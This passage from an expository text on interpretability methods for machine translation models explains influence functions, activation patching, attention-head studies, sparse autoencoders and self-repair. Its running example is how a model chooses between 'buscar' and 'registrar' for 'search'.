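Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics. Let $m$ be the logit difference, $\theta$ the model's parameters, $n$ the number of training sentences and $L(s)$ the loss on sentence $s$, meaning how badly the model predicts it. Removing $s$ changes $m$ by about

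$$\Delta m \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla_\theta m^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(s)$$

The first factor is the direction in which moving the parameters would change the choice of verb, and the last is the direction in which sentence $s$ pulled them during training. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average loss and describes how firmly the rest of the data holds the parameters in place.

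For example, suppose a model with a single parameter learns only how often "search" becomes each verb, from 1,100 invented sentences with "buscar" and 700 with "registrar". Its logit difference is the natural logarithm of 1,100/700, or about 0.45. The formula gives −1/1,100 for each "buscar" sentence, so removing any one of them lowers the logit difference by about 0.0009, too little to change the model's choice.

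The formula is a straight-line estimate, so it gets less accurate as the change gets larger. In the same model, at 0.0009 per sentence, it predicts that removing 497 "buscar" sentences would bring the two verbs level. The true number is 400, because each removal makes the remaining sentences count for more.

In a real network, $H$ has as many rows and columns as there are parameters. With 60 million parameters, a modest size, $H$ has 3.6 million billion entries, so Koh and Liang approximated the product without writing out the matrix. A researcher still needs a gradient for every training sentence under consideration. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used further approximations to apply the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They noticed that a training text's influence fell to almost nothing when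 its key phrases appeared in the reverse of their order in the test text.

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) found that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones, and that they depended on details of training. The theory assumes that training has reached a stable minimum, but large networks seldom reach one.

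Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's planted association would make a good test, because a reliable method should trace "tu" to the 6,000 altered sentences. For a commercial system, only the company that holds the training data could run such a search.

### When attributions disagree

When researchers have no planted cause to check against, they can still see whether different methods agree. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and Schommer (2025), in *Quantifying the Overlap*, applied three methods to OPUS-MT models for four language pairs: attention weights, the size of the gradient, and value zeroing, which blanks what one token passes to the others and measures how much their hidden states change. They kept only the strongest link in each row of each method's map. Attention and value zeroing shared 57 to 67 per cent of these links. The gradient shared 22 to 25 per cent with attention and 14 to 16 per cent with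 value zeroing.

An investigator who switched from attention to gradients would therefore usually blame a different word. The disagreement may come partly from a weak gradient score, since Nourbakhsh and colleagues ignored the gradients' signs and didn't smooth them, and Ding and colleagues had shown that unsmoothed gradients are noisy in a Transformer. But it is also partly legitimate, because the methods measure different things. The word whose removal would lower the probability most may not be the word that contributed most to the hidden state.

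Nourbakhsh and colleagues tried to rank the methods by usefulness, building the maps into new models as a guide to which words to combine. For French to English, the BLEU score rose from 28.8 to 40.0 with attention maps but only to 30.0 with gradient maps. However, the maps came from sentence pairs that included the finished translation, and the new models also received them during testing, which gave the models indirect information about the answer. The higher score therefore doesn't show that attention describes the original model better. A map that only linked words of the same grammatical class raised the score further, to 43.5, although it contained no information about how any model works.

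Agreement with people can't show that an attribution is faithful either, only that it is plausible. If OPUS-MT translates a consumer as masculine because of the word "scotch", an attribution that names "scotch" is faithful whether or not anyone finds it reasonable. If the model relied on a punctuation mark, the faithful attribution will look absurd, and a researcher who filters out punctuation will never see it. Hackenbuchner and colleagues state that they don't claim their explanations are faithful.

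The best available check is to change the word and translate again, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did with "However". This works even in a closed app. If "Can I search the house?" comes out with "registrar" and "Can I search the car?" with "buscar", the object affects the verb. But the test doesn't locate the effect inside the network. In one model, an attention head in the encoder might add information about "car" to the hidden state at "search". In another, the decoder might attend directly to "car" when it generates the verb. Removing "car" could shift the logit difference by 1.09 in both models, and the scores for every other word could match too, but an engineer who wanted to strengthen the influence of "car" would have to change a different component in each.

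## From 2024: intervening on components of large language models that translate

Removing "car" from the sentence shows how much the word matters, but not which component passes its influence on to the verb. To find that component, a researcher has to change the outputs of individual components while keeping the sentence the same. From 2024 onward, several groups did this in decoder-only language models. They found that translation depends heavily on a small share of the attention heads. It is much less clear that any of these heads makes a model write "registrar" instead of "buscar".

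### Patching one head

Activation patching compares two runs on inputs that are nearly alike but need different outputs. "Can I search the car?" has a convenient partner in "Can I search for the car?", which asks about looking for the car and therefore needs "buscar". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a language model translates both correctly, unlike the model in the earlier examples. After "¿Puedo", the logit of "registrar" minus that of "buscar" is +2.0 for "search the car" and −1.5 for "search for the car". A researcher then takes these steps:

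1. Run the model on "Can I search the car?" followed by "¿Puedo", and save every head's output at "Puedo", the position from which the model predicts the verb.
2. Run it on "Can I search for the car?" followed by the same "¿Puedo", and note the logit difference of −1.5.
3. Repeat step 2, but replace one head's output at "Puedo" with the output saved in step 1. All later layers then work with the replacement.
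4. Note the new logit difference, here +0.25.

With $D$ as the logit difference, the share of the gap that the patch recovers is

$$R = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{for}}}{D_{\text{the}} - D_{\text{for}}} = \frac{0.25 - (-1.5)}{2.0 - (-1.5)} = 0.5$$

Before the patch, "buscar" is about 4.5 times as likely as "registrar". Afterwards, "registrar" is 1.3 times as likely as "buscar", although the English sentence still contains "search for". The researcher repeats the procedure for every other head and feed-forward layer. A recovery of 0.5 doesn't mean that the head is responsible for half the effect, because another head might recover 0.7 by itself if the two carry overlapping information.

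The extra word "for" complicates patching at earlier positions because it moves "the" and "car" one place to the right. The researcher has to match these tokens by hand or find sentences of equal length. Patching at "search" would change nothing, because a decoder-only model has no access to later words there and the two questions are identical up to and including "search". Every component therefore has the same output at that word in both runs, and the information that distinguishes the two verbs has to enter at the next word or later.

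### Following a path and removing a head

Suppose the patched head is in layer 9. It adds its output to the running sum, which every later component reads, so activation patching measures all the consequences together. One part of the effect goes straight to the final scoring. If we ignore a rescaling step just before that scoring, this direct part is

$$(w_{\text{registrar}} - w_{\text{buscar}}) \cdot (a_{\text{the}} - a_{\text{for}})$$

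where $a_{\text{the}}$ and $a_{\text{for}}$ are the head's outputs in the two runs. The rest passes through later components. A feed-forward layer further up might respond to the head's output and add a vector that favours "registrar".

Path patching measures one such route at a time. To test the route from the head to the feed-forward layer in layer 20, the researcher calculates what the feed-forward layer would have produced if the head's output had changed but every component in between had kept its original output. She then reruns the model with this result in place of the feed-forward layer's output. In the invented example, 0.30 of the total effect of 1.75 might reach the verbs directly, 1.20 through layer 20, and the remaining 0.25 through other routes. An engineer would learn that layer 20 is worth changing too. In a real network, the effects of separate routes may not add up to the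 total.

Ablation, which switches a component off or replaces its output with an average, needs only one input and can give a very different result from patching. For example, one head might make the later layers favour Spanish tokens over English ones. Its output would be the same for both car questions, so copying it from one run to the other would change nothing, but ablating it might stop the model from writing Spanish.

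The table compares this head with the one in layer 9, again with invented numbers. The ablations use the sentence "Can I search the car?", where "registrar" has a probability of 0.80 before ablation.

| | Probability of "registrar" after ablation | Logit difference after ablation | Gap recovered by patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head that favours Spanish | 0.05 | +2.0 | 0 |
| Head in layer 9 | 0.73 | +1.4 | 0.5 |

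Removing the head that favours Spanish lowers the logits of both verbs by the same amount relative to English tokens, so "registrar" stays as far ahead of "buscar" as before. This head is necessary for translation but does not affect the choice between the verbs. A researcher who ranks heads by how much removing each one lowers the correct token's probability will still rank it far above the head in layer 9.

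### Single words with a single answer

In *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used path patching to find the components that matter when a model translates one word. They worked mainly with Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with about 7 billion parameters and 32 attention heads in each of its 32 layers. Their word lists contained 139 Chinese, 120 German, 115 Russian and 118 French words, mostly nouns. A typical prompt labels the word "flower" as English and ends with a label for Chinese. The altered prompts used for patching keep this structure but change the parts that make it a translation task.

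Instead of exchanging a head's whole output, they exchanged only the part that lies along certain directions, which they had estimated by comparing prompts that call for translation with prompts that don't. If $P$ projects a vector onto those directions, the patched output is

$$\tilde{a} = P\,a_{\text{altered}} + (I - P)\,a_{\text{original}}$$

Patching only selected directions keeps information unrelated to translation out of the comparison. But such a patch can change the output by activating a pathway that is normally dormant, and patching the whole component may then show no such effect.

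Zhang and colleagues found that fewer than 5 per cent of components were crucial to translation. Some of the crucial attention heads extracted the source word, others responded to signs that a translation should follow, such as the language label, and others tracked position. Feed-forward layers then combined this information into hidden states that resembled English before the model produced the target word. The last feed-forward layer had a particularly large effect, although the estimate of its size appears to be lower in the published paper than in the first version. The effect is also hard to interpret because no other layer comes between this one and the final scoring, so it may mostly strengthen a word that earlier layers had already made the most likely choice.

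To check that the crucial heads matter for whole sentences, the researchers trained only those heads further on human translations. They compared this with training all parameters and with training the same number of parameters in randomly chosen components.

| BLEU score of Llama-2-7B | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 15.6 | 17.0 | 4.4 |
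| All parameters | 20.4 | 30.3 | 20.2 |
| Crucial heads | 21.3 | 30.7 | 20.8 |
| Random components | 16.9 | 26.4 | 15.8 |

Training about 4 per cent of the parameters worked slightly better than training all of them. For Czech, the researchers used the heads they had identified for English to Chinese, so these heads matter for more than one language pair. But training randomly chosen components produced about 70 per cent of the gain in both directions out of English. Training many different parts of the model can evidently improve its translation, and a rise in BLEU after training doesn't show what a head contributed beforehand.

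The result is also limited to words with direct translations, which Zhang and colleagues chose so that the text of each prompt would determine the next token. This made the measurements clean but excluded the problem that "search" poses. A head that copies the meaning of "flower" to the end of the prompt is crucial to this task even if it would have no effect on a choice between two possible verbs.

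### Heads that connect source and target words

In encoder-decoder models, attention averaged over many heads gave poor word alignments. In *Token Alignment Heads*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) found individual heads in decoder-only models that map source tokens to target tokens. These made up a small fraction of the heads in every model they studied, and largely the same ones were active for different language pairs. Removing them sharply reduced translation performance and had varied effects on other multilingual tasks, while removing randomly chosen other heads made little difference to translation. During training, the number of alignment heads rose rapidly, levelled off and then fell.

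Their score for a head is easy to state. For each target token $t$, find the source token that receives the head's largest weight and check whether it is the one, $k_t$, that a word alignment links to $t$. The score over $N$ tokens is the share of matches:

$$\text{TS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_{k} \alpha_{t,k} = k_t\right]$$

*AlignAtt4LLM* (2026) applies the score in a system that translates speech while the speaker is still talking. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini supplied the word alignments, and the developers kept the eight best heads per language pair in Gemma, a family of open models from Google. Most of these heads were in a limited range of later layers. When the system drafts the next piece of a translation, it checks whether the heads attend to source words that it may already rely on. In 78 test texts, the heads gave only 17 per cent of their attention to the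 source and 81 per cent to other parts of the prompt, even though the developers had chosen them for alignment.

Although an alignment head connects the Spanish verb to "search", its score doesn't help locate the choice of verb because, like any measure of word alignment, it is equally high for "buscar" and "registrar". A more serious problem is that the hidden state at "search" is the same for both car questions. A head that put all its weight on "search" while the model predicted the verb would therefore add the same vector in both runs, and patching it would recover none of the gap.

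Such a head could bring the word "search" to the verb's position, but another component would have to bring the information from "for" or "car" that separates the senses. Real heads divide their attention weight among several words, so an alignment head might also bring some of this information, but its alignment score wouldn't show whether it does. The ablations by Liu and colleagues don't show this either, because a model that loses its connection to the source will do badly on every word, ambiguous or not.

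### Separate heads for language and for meaning

*Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026) extended patching from single words to sentences. The researchers divided translation into two tasks, writing in the right language and writing something equivalent to the source, and looked for the heads responsible for each. They studied base models, which have had no training in following instructions, from Google's Gemma-3, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen-3 families, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The models translated between English and ten other languages, including Spanish. The texts came from FLORES-200, which has the same sentences in about 200 languages. The researchers used 997 sentences to find the heads and another 1,012 to test them.

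An intact prompt contains five English sentences with their Spanish translations, followed by a new English sentence. It contains no instruction, so the model has to infer the task from the examples. The researchers removed information about the target language by replacing the Spanish translations with correct translations into other languages, such as Russian or Hindi. They removed the match in meaning between the paired sentences by replacing the translations with unrelated Spanish sentences.

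A translated sentence has many tokens, so they also needed a rule for where to patch. They supplied the human translation $y$ token by token after both the intact prompt $c$ and the corrupted prompt $\tilde{c}$, and picked the position at which the model's predictions differed most:

$$i^{*} = \arg\max_{i} \sum_{v} p(v \mid c, y_{<i}) \log \frac{p(v \mid c, y_{<i})}{p(v \mid \tilde{c}, y_{<i})}$$

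At that position they replaced the output of head $l$ in the corrupted run with its average over intact prompts, and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token rose. If that token has probability $q_0$ in the corrupted run and $q_l$ after the patch, the head's effect is

$$\Delta_l = \log \frac{q_l}{q_0}$$

In each direction, five to ten heads stood out, fewer than 1 per cent of the total, and they were largely the same heads from one language pair to the next. The researchers use "language heads" for those that restore the target language and "translation heads" for those that restore the correspondence of meaning. The two sets are distinct but overlap. When the researchers compared the top 5 per cent of each kind, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one was 0.13. For lists of equal length, this means that each shares a little under a quarter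 of its heads with the other.

The strongest evidence that the heads matter comes from steering. Lasnier and colleagues averaged each head's output over intact prompts and added these fixed vectors to the running sum at every token the model wrote. The new prompt contained only the English sentence, with no examples or instruction. When steered with about 1 per cent of the language heads and 1 per cent of the translation heads, Gemma-3-12B translated about as well as it did when told which languages to use. Steering with only one kind of head worked much less well. Wang and colleagues (2024) had earlier used steering to reduce the number of translations into the wrong language, but it did not improve translation quality.

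Removing language heads caused different errors from removing translation heads. In translation out of English, setting 1 per cent of the language heads to zero left Gemma-3-12B unable to keep to the target language, and it switched between several languages within a sentence. Removing translation heads reduced quality more gradually, and the model often repeated the source or translated it badly. In translation into English, removing translation heads did more damage than removing language heads, but the output stayed in English in both cases. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to training data dominated by English, which makes English the default. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads did not have these effects.

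The researchers could also replace the translation-head vector for one language pair with that of another with almost no loss, except when the target was a language the models write poorly, such as Wolof. When they applied the final scoring to a vector from a language head for French, the top tokens included "French" and "Québec". The vectors from translation heads gave an incoherent mixture of scripts and word fragments, including "Pérez" and "Pokémon". A vector that is the same for every sentence can't specify whether to inspect a car or look for one. It apparently prompts the model to express the source sentence again, while other parts of the network supply its meaning.

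### What the middle layers contain

Some researchers have studied the order in which the parts of a translation appear. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2 models translate single words between languages such as French and Chinese, and applied the scoring step normally used after the last layer to the hidden states of each layer. In the middle layers, the English word often scored higher than the correct word in the target language. When the models translated "fleur" into Chinese, for instance, "flower" came first. The target word scored higher only in the last layers.

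This could mean that the model translates into English and then out of it again. Wendler and colleagues preferred another interpretation, in which the middle layers represent concepts that lie closer to English words than to others because of the training data. The difference matters when translating from Spanish to German, where "registrar" becomes "durchsuchen" and "buscar" becomes "suchen". If the middle layers kept only the English word "search", the model would lose the distinction and have to infer it again from the context, whereas concepts can keep the two verbs apart even when "search" is the top-scoring token for both. The top-scoring token therefore can't show whether the model has already distinguished the two senses.

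*Semantic Pivots Enable Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025) gives another reason for caution. It reports that some single-word translations, traced through the layers, passed through a related word that wasn't a translation. "Bronchitis", for example, passed through "lung". If "police" scored highly in a middle layer before "registrar", that might likewise be a sign of the right context, but it wouldn't show that the model had chosen the verb.

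Patching gives firmer evidence about order. Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues, in *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?*, copied hidden states from one word-translation prompt into another and found that the hidden state contains the output language at an earlier layer than the concept. Suppose one prompt asks for "lemon" in Italian and another for "book" in Chinese. If a researcher copies the hidden state at the end of the Italian prompt into the Chinese one at a suitable middle layer, the model should write "libro", the Italian for "book". Copying it at a later layer should produce "limone", because the hidden state now contains the concept as well.

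Dumas and colleagues could change either the concept or the language without changing the other. When they averaged the hidden states for a concept over several language pairs and inserted the average, the translation improved. One possible reason is that languages rarely share the same ambiguities. An average over Spanish "registrar" and German "durchsuchen" would indicate inspection more clearly than English "search" does.

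Of the patching experiments described here, this one comes closest to a test of word choice, because replacing one meaning with another changes the word the model produces. But "lemon" and "book" enter the network as different vectors, while "search" enters as the same vector in both senses. The component that carries the concept "book" may also not be the one that combines "search" with "car".

### Features for senses and for starting to translate

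Single heads and neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so some researchers divide hidden states differently. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_{i} f_i\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, each $d_i$ is a direction in the dictionary, and $f_i$ is how strongly that direction is active. Training keeps nearly all the $f_i$ at zero for any one token. Researchers call the directions features and try to work out what activates each one. Ideally, one feature would be active when "search" means inspect and another when it means look for.

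In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoders separate the senses of ambiguous words in this way. The autoencoders that did best on the usual measures, which reward accurate reconstruction with few active features, were not necessarily better at separating senses. Deeper layers and the attention mechanism contributed to the separation, which is plausible because only attention can bring in information from the other words that show the sense. But the study didn't involve translation, and a feature that differs between senses may still have no effect on the next word, just as information found by a probe may have none.

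Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Translation Switch*, isolated a small cluster of features that is active when a model begins to translate. Amplifying these features improved translations and reduced hallucinations across various language pairs. The features led the model to write tokens that explicitly frame the text as a translation, which kept it on the task. The researchers then trained the model on examples that did not activate the features on their own, which made training more efficient.

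*Finding the Translation Switch* gives good evidence that the features it identifies affect whether a model translates. These features should be equally active for "search the car" and "search for the car", though, so they are unlikely to be the reason a model translates the officer's question with "buscar". An engineer should examine them if the model answers the question instead of translating it.

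### Does a component that enables translation also choose the word?

The same doubt applies to the crucial heads. An intervention can only reveal what differs between the two runs it compares. Zhang and colleagues removed or altered the signs of a translation task, and Lasnier and colleagues removed the target language or the correspondence of meaning, but neither group replaced one sense of a word with another.

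Suppose, in the car question, that the examples in the prompt are unrelated Spanish sentences, which don't lead the model to translate. To use invented numbers, after "¿Puedo" the model gives "registrar" a probability of 0.002 and "buscar" 0.001. Patching a translation head raises these to 0.20 and 0.10. The log-probability of "registrar" rises by 4.6, a very large effect. But the patch multiplies both probabilities by 100, so "registrar" is still twice as likely as "buscar", and the head has not favoured either verb.

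Lasnier and colleagues' patching method makes such an outcome more likely, because it inserts an average over many prompts instead of the output from one intact run. If a head pushes towards the meaning "inspection" in one sentence and an unrelated meaning in the next, these contributions largely cancel out in the average. Information about the language and the task remains, because all the prompts share it. The researchers wanted to find this shared information, but a head that settles the senses of individual words could have scored close to zero as a result.

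They also tried patching at the first token, the third and a random one instead of the position their rule selected, and the top heads were similar each time. For language heads in Gemma-3-4B, the first token gave the same top two as the rule did. In Gemma-3-12B, steering worked equally well with heads from any of these positions, although smaller models were more sensitive to the position. If the heads chose particular renderings, different heads would probably matter for a verb, an article and a name. The similarity fits a general function better, such as keeping the model in Spanish or directing it to the source.

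Translation heads may still play a part in choosing words. A head that transfers content from the source at every position could transfer "car" when the model is about to write the verb, and so affect the choice of verb. The poor translations that Lasnier and colleagues got when they ablated translation heads may include wrong senses, but their reported scores cover whole translations and don't separate wrong senses from other errors.

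The lists of heads from different studies also depend on what each study compared. In Llama-2-7B, Lasnier and colleagues classified four of Zhang and colleagues' top five English-to-Chinese heads as language heads. This makes sense because Zhang's altered prompts often removed the target language. Zhang's most important head had an effect close to zero in Lasnier's test. However, three of the top five heads from Wang and colleagues were among the top five translation heads. The alignment heads that Liu and colleagues found in a small Qwen model were not on either list, which Lasnier's team attributed to the different aims of the two methods. Comparing two senses of a word could produce another list.

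Such an experiment would hold the language, the task and as many words as possible constant. The pair "search the car" and "search for the car" is a good start, but a head that recovers half the gap when patched might only respond to the preposition. A researcher could check this by patching the same head between "Can I ask the man?" and "Can I ask for the man?". If the patch changes the Spanish verb there too, the head probably responds to "for" rather than to anything about searching.

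A better pair would keep the question the same and change the sentence before it. "The officer stopped a driver" suggests an inspection, while "The driver forgot his parking spot" suggests a missing car. With "Can I search the car?" after each, any difference in the verb's logits comes from the context. The hidden state at "search" can differ between the runs because the words that distinguish the two situations come before it, so the researcher can patch there as well as at "Puedo". She should measure the logit difference between the verbs, patch in the output from one particular run instead of an average, and repeat the test with other wordings of the same two situations. A head that recovers much of the gap each time would be a much better candidate for having chosen "registrar" than one whose removal stops the model from translating.

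## Why interventions do not single out one component

Even a careful patching experiment may find several components that each seem to determine the verb, or none that does. Either result can occur simply because the components' contributions add together. In this invented example, the logit difference of 0.45 in favour of "buscar" is the sum of contributions from three attention heads (A, B and D) and one feed-forward layer (C).

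| Component removed | Its contribution | Logit difference without it | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | +0.45 | buscar |
| Head A | +1.20 | −0.75 | registrar |
| Head B | +0.90 | −0.45 | registrar |
| Layer C | −1.50 | +1.95 | buscar |
| Head D | −0.15 | +0.60 | buscar |

A researcher who removes only head A will conclude that A chose "buscar", and one who removes only head B will conclude the same about B. Both measurements are correct, because "buscar" leads by just 0.45 and each head contributes more than that, so the model produces "buscar" only when both heads are in place.

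Either head can lose this importance without itself changing. If layer C contributed −0.50 instead of −1.50, "buscar" would lead by 1.45, and removing A or B alone would no longer reverse the choice.

The table treats C's contribution as the same whether or not A is present. But if C comes after A in the network, its input is a hidden state that includes A's output, so C's output can change when A is removed. Suppose C then contributes only −0.50. The sum is 0.90 − 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.25, the model still writes "buscar", and A seems to contribute only 0.20. A dormant head that added 1.00 whenever A was missing would have the same effect. An engineer who ranked components by ablation would think A unimportant, although no component contributes more to "buscar" in the intact model.

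### Why the sum is only approximate

Just before the final scoring, a Transformer divides the hidden state by a number $S$ that grows in proportion to the vector's length. If $c_i$ is the output of component $i$, and we leave out constant terms, the logit difference is

$$z_{\text{buscar}} - z_{\text{registrar}} = \frac{1}{S} \sum_i (w_{\text{buscar}} - w_{\text{registrar}}) \cdot c_i$$

Every component affects $S$, so removing one rescales the contributions of all the others.

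Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "buscar" has a logit of 12.00 and "registrar" 11.55, and that A's contribution of 1.20 goes entirely to "buscar". If removing A shrinks $S$ so that every remaining contribution grows by 5 per cent, the logit of "buscar" falls to 11.34 instead of 10.80, just over half the expected drop. The logit of "registrar" also grows, to 12.13, so "registrar" leads by 0.79 instead of 0.75. The rescaling multiplies both logits by the same positive number, so it can't reverse their order by itself. It can therefore mislead a researcher who tracks only the logit of "buscar" much more than one who tracks the difference between the two logits.

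### Compensation in language models

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much compensation occurs in real models. In one experiment they ran Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, on a million tokens from the collection of texts used to train it. For each head they calculated the direct effect, which is the amount the head itself adds to the logit of the correct next token. They then replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and recorded how far the logit really fell. Self-repair is the difference between the change in the logit, $\Delta z$, and the change in the head's direct effect, $\Delta \text{DE}$:

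$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta z - \Delta \text{DE}$$

Applied to the logit difference in the car example, with layer C compensating for head A, this gives −0.20 − (−1.20) = 1.00.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families. The repair was incomplete on average, so removing a head still did some harm. It also varied greatly between tokens, and on some tokens the model did better without the head. An investigator therefore can't infer from an average over a million tokens whether the network compensated for a missing head in one five-word question.

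Rescaling may account for about 30 per cent of the self-repair. Another part comes from neurons in feed-forward layers that normally cancel some of what earlier components add, as layer C does in the example. When the head is removed, these neurons have less to cancel. The neurons that do this vary with the prompt.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) had already found that when they removed a whole attention layer, another layer compensated. Late feed-forward layers also tended to lower the score of the most likely token. The compensation occurred even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages it to develop backup components. McGrath and colleagues analysed factual recall, and neither study tested translation.

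### Forcing a head's attention

The closest evidence from translation concerns pronouns. In German, English "it" becomes "er" for a key, "sie" for a bag and "es" for a car, because the pronoun has to match the gender of the noun it refers to. If the noun is in the previous sentence, the model has to use that sentence to choose the pronoun.

*Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models* (Mąka, Semerci and colleagues, 2024) examines every attention head in two encoder-decoder models, OPUS-MT for English to German and the multilingual NLLB-200 for English to German and French. It compares each model's accuracy before and after changing one head, using contrastive evaluation on 12,000 German and 14,000 French examples.

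To change a head, they forced its attention weight on a chosen word to a fixed value $C$. Let $s_k$ be the head's raw score for position $k$, before softmax turns the scores into weights. For a word $x$ that consists of one token, the new score is

$$\tilde{s}_x = \log\left(\frac{C}{1-C} \sum_{k \neq x} \exp(s_k)\right)$$

All other raw scores stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head gives the noun a weight of 0.20, a verb 0.50 and a full stop 0.30. With $C = 0.99$, the verb and the full stop share the remaining 0.01 in their original ratio of five to three. With $C = 0.01$, the verb gets 0.62 and the full stop 0.37.

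A follow-up paper, *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Mąka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes three meanings of a head's "function". A head *attends* to a word if it gives that word a large weight on average. This attention is *necessary* if accuracy falls when researchers force the weight to 0.01, and *beneficial* if accuracy rises when they force it to 0.99. Some heads from the 2024 experiments have some of these properties but not others.

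| Head | Attends | Necessary | Beneficial |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT, decoder layer 6, head 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| OPUS-MT, encoder layer 2, head 8 | no | no | yes |
| NLLB-200 into German, decoder layer 9, head 9 | yes | yes | no |
| NLLB-200 into French, the same head | yes | no | no |

The OPUS-MT decoder head, which connects the German pronoun to the German noun, was the most influential head in the model. Forcing its weight to 0.01 lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points, and forcing it to 0.99 raised accuracy from 78.4 to 83.5 per cent in the version that reads one earlier sentence. The encoder head normally gives the noun little weight, but forcing it to give more raised accuracy by up to two points. An investigator who chose which heads to test by their attention weights would have missed the encoder head.

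Many heads attended to a relevant word without affecting accuracy. Six heads in OPUS-MT stood out for connecting the German pronoun to the English one, but intervening on only two of them changed accuracy. When NLLB-200 translated into French, several encoder heads connected the English pronoun to its noun, but intervening on any of them did not change accuracy. NLLB-200 already chose the right French pronoun in 92 per cent of examples, compared with 78 per cent for German. This leaves less room for gains, but it doesn't explain why accuracy did not drop.

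Setting a head's attention to one word at 99 per cent also leaves almost none for any other word. Mąka and colleagues therefore disregarded drops in accuracy at 99 per cent and gains at 1 per cent.

They then trained selected heads to give the relevant words more weight. In the OPUS-MT version without earlier sentences, training the decoder head raised pronoun accuracy from 81.5 to 86.4 per cent, with almost no change in BLEU. Training one head can evidently improve a model's pronouns but, as with the crucial heads in Llama-2-7B, the gain alone doesn't show what the head contributed before training.

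Mąka and colleagues tested for redundancy by forcing the most beneficial heads in pairs. If forcing one head adds three points, forcing another adds two, and forcing both adds four, the overlap is one point in five, or 20 per cent. The overlap was typically below 20 per cent for German and between 15 and 26 per cent for French, so they considered redundancy to be limited. But the overlap between these improvements doesn't show whether one head would compensate for the loss of another in the unchanged model.

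### Fifty scenarios in four language models

The 2026 study moved to decoder-only models with 1 to 9 billion parameters: two sizes of EuroLLM, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3. The models translated from English into German, French, Polish and Russian. Mąka and colleagues examined pronoun gender, formality, inflection and omitted verbs, and each of the 50 "phenomena" they report is a combination of a model, a language and one of these four.

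Omitted verbs are the case most similar to the problem with "search". English allows "I did" as an answer to "Did you search the car?", but many languages need a full verb there. To translate the answer into one of those languages, the model has to get both the verb and its sense from the question.

Testing every head in the smaller EuroLLM would have required 3,840 evaluations per dataset, because the model has 384 heads and there were ten relations between words to test for each. The researchers therefore used gradients to estimate which attention weights would improve the choice between the correct word and its rivals. They forced mainly the 3 per cent of combinations with the highest gradients, which cut the computation by more than 96 per cent. They calculated the gradients only from examples that the model got wrong, which is a sensible way to find beneficial heads but can miss a head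 that the model already relies on successfully.

In the smaller EuroLLM, head 9 of layer 14 gave the English pronoun a lot of weight while the model chose the target-language pronoun. Setting that weight to values from 0.01 to 0.99 never moved accuracy outside the margin of error. A head in layer 24 that attended to the context for omitted verbs gave the same result. Both heads attend to a relevant word, but their attention is neither necessary nor beneficial.

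Mąka and colleagues suspect redundancy, since other heads attend to the same words. This is plausible, but they didn't reduce the attention of two such heads to 0.01 at the same time. If accuracy fell only when both heads lost their attention, that would confirm redundancy. If it still didn't fall, the heads' attention to that word might have no effect on the choice.

How general the heads appeared to be also depended on how function was defined. For gender, many of the same heads attended to the relevant words in every language, but far fewer improved accuracy in every language. For omitted verbs, the overlap across languages was large on both measures. The accuracy changes for formality and inflection were not statistically significant.

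How much changing a head helps depends on how an engineer makes the change. Forcing the attention of one EuroLLM head raised German pronoun accuracy by 3.6 points, but training the head to attend in the same way raised it by only 1.0. For another head, the gains were 2.8 and 2.7 points. Choosing between these two heads by the gain from forcing would therefore select the one that improves accuracy less when trained.

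### Several circuits for one behaviour

If no single head is responsible for a choice, perhaps a particular group of components is. A circuit is a set of connections between components that supports a task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether each task has only one circuit. Their main task was to complete sentences such as "After Ana and Luis parked, Luis gave the keys to", where the right name is "Ana".

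Working with GPT-2, an early language model, they trained a switch for each of its roughly 32,500 connections. The training minimised

$$L = L_{\text{fidelity}} + \lambda_s L_{\text{sparsity}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_o L_{\text{overlap}}$$

The first two terms favour correct answers and few connections. $L_{\text{complete}}$ favours circuits whose removal makes the rest of the network fail, and $L_{\text{overlap}}$ penalises connections that belong to a circuit found earlier. The numbers $\lambda$ weight the terms.

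Chen and colleagues found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each produced the right name every time with all other connections switched off. The two shared only 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of those in either. When the researchers repeated the search 20 times, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in every circuit.

In the car example, there are fifteen ways to keep at least one of the four components, and eight of them produce "buscar". Head A alone is enough, and so is head B alone, although these two sets share no components. The number of possible sets grows so fast with the size of a network that many different sets reach nearly the same sum. Chen and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that a task will therefore have several circuits with little overlap.

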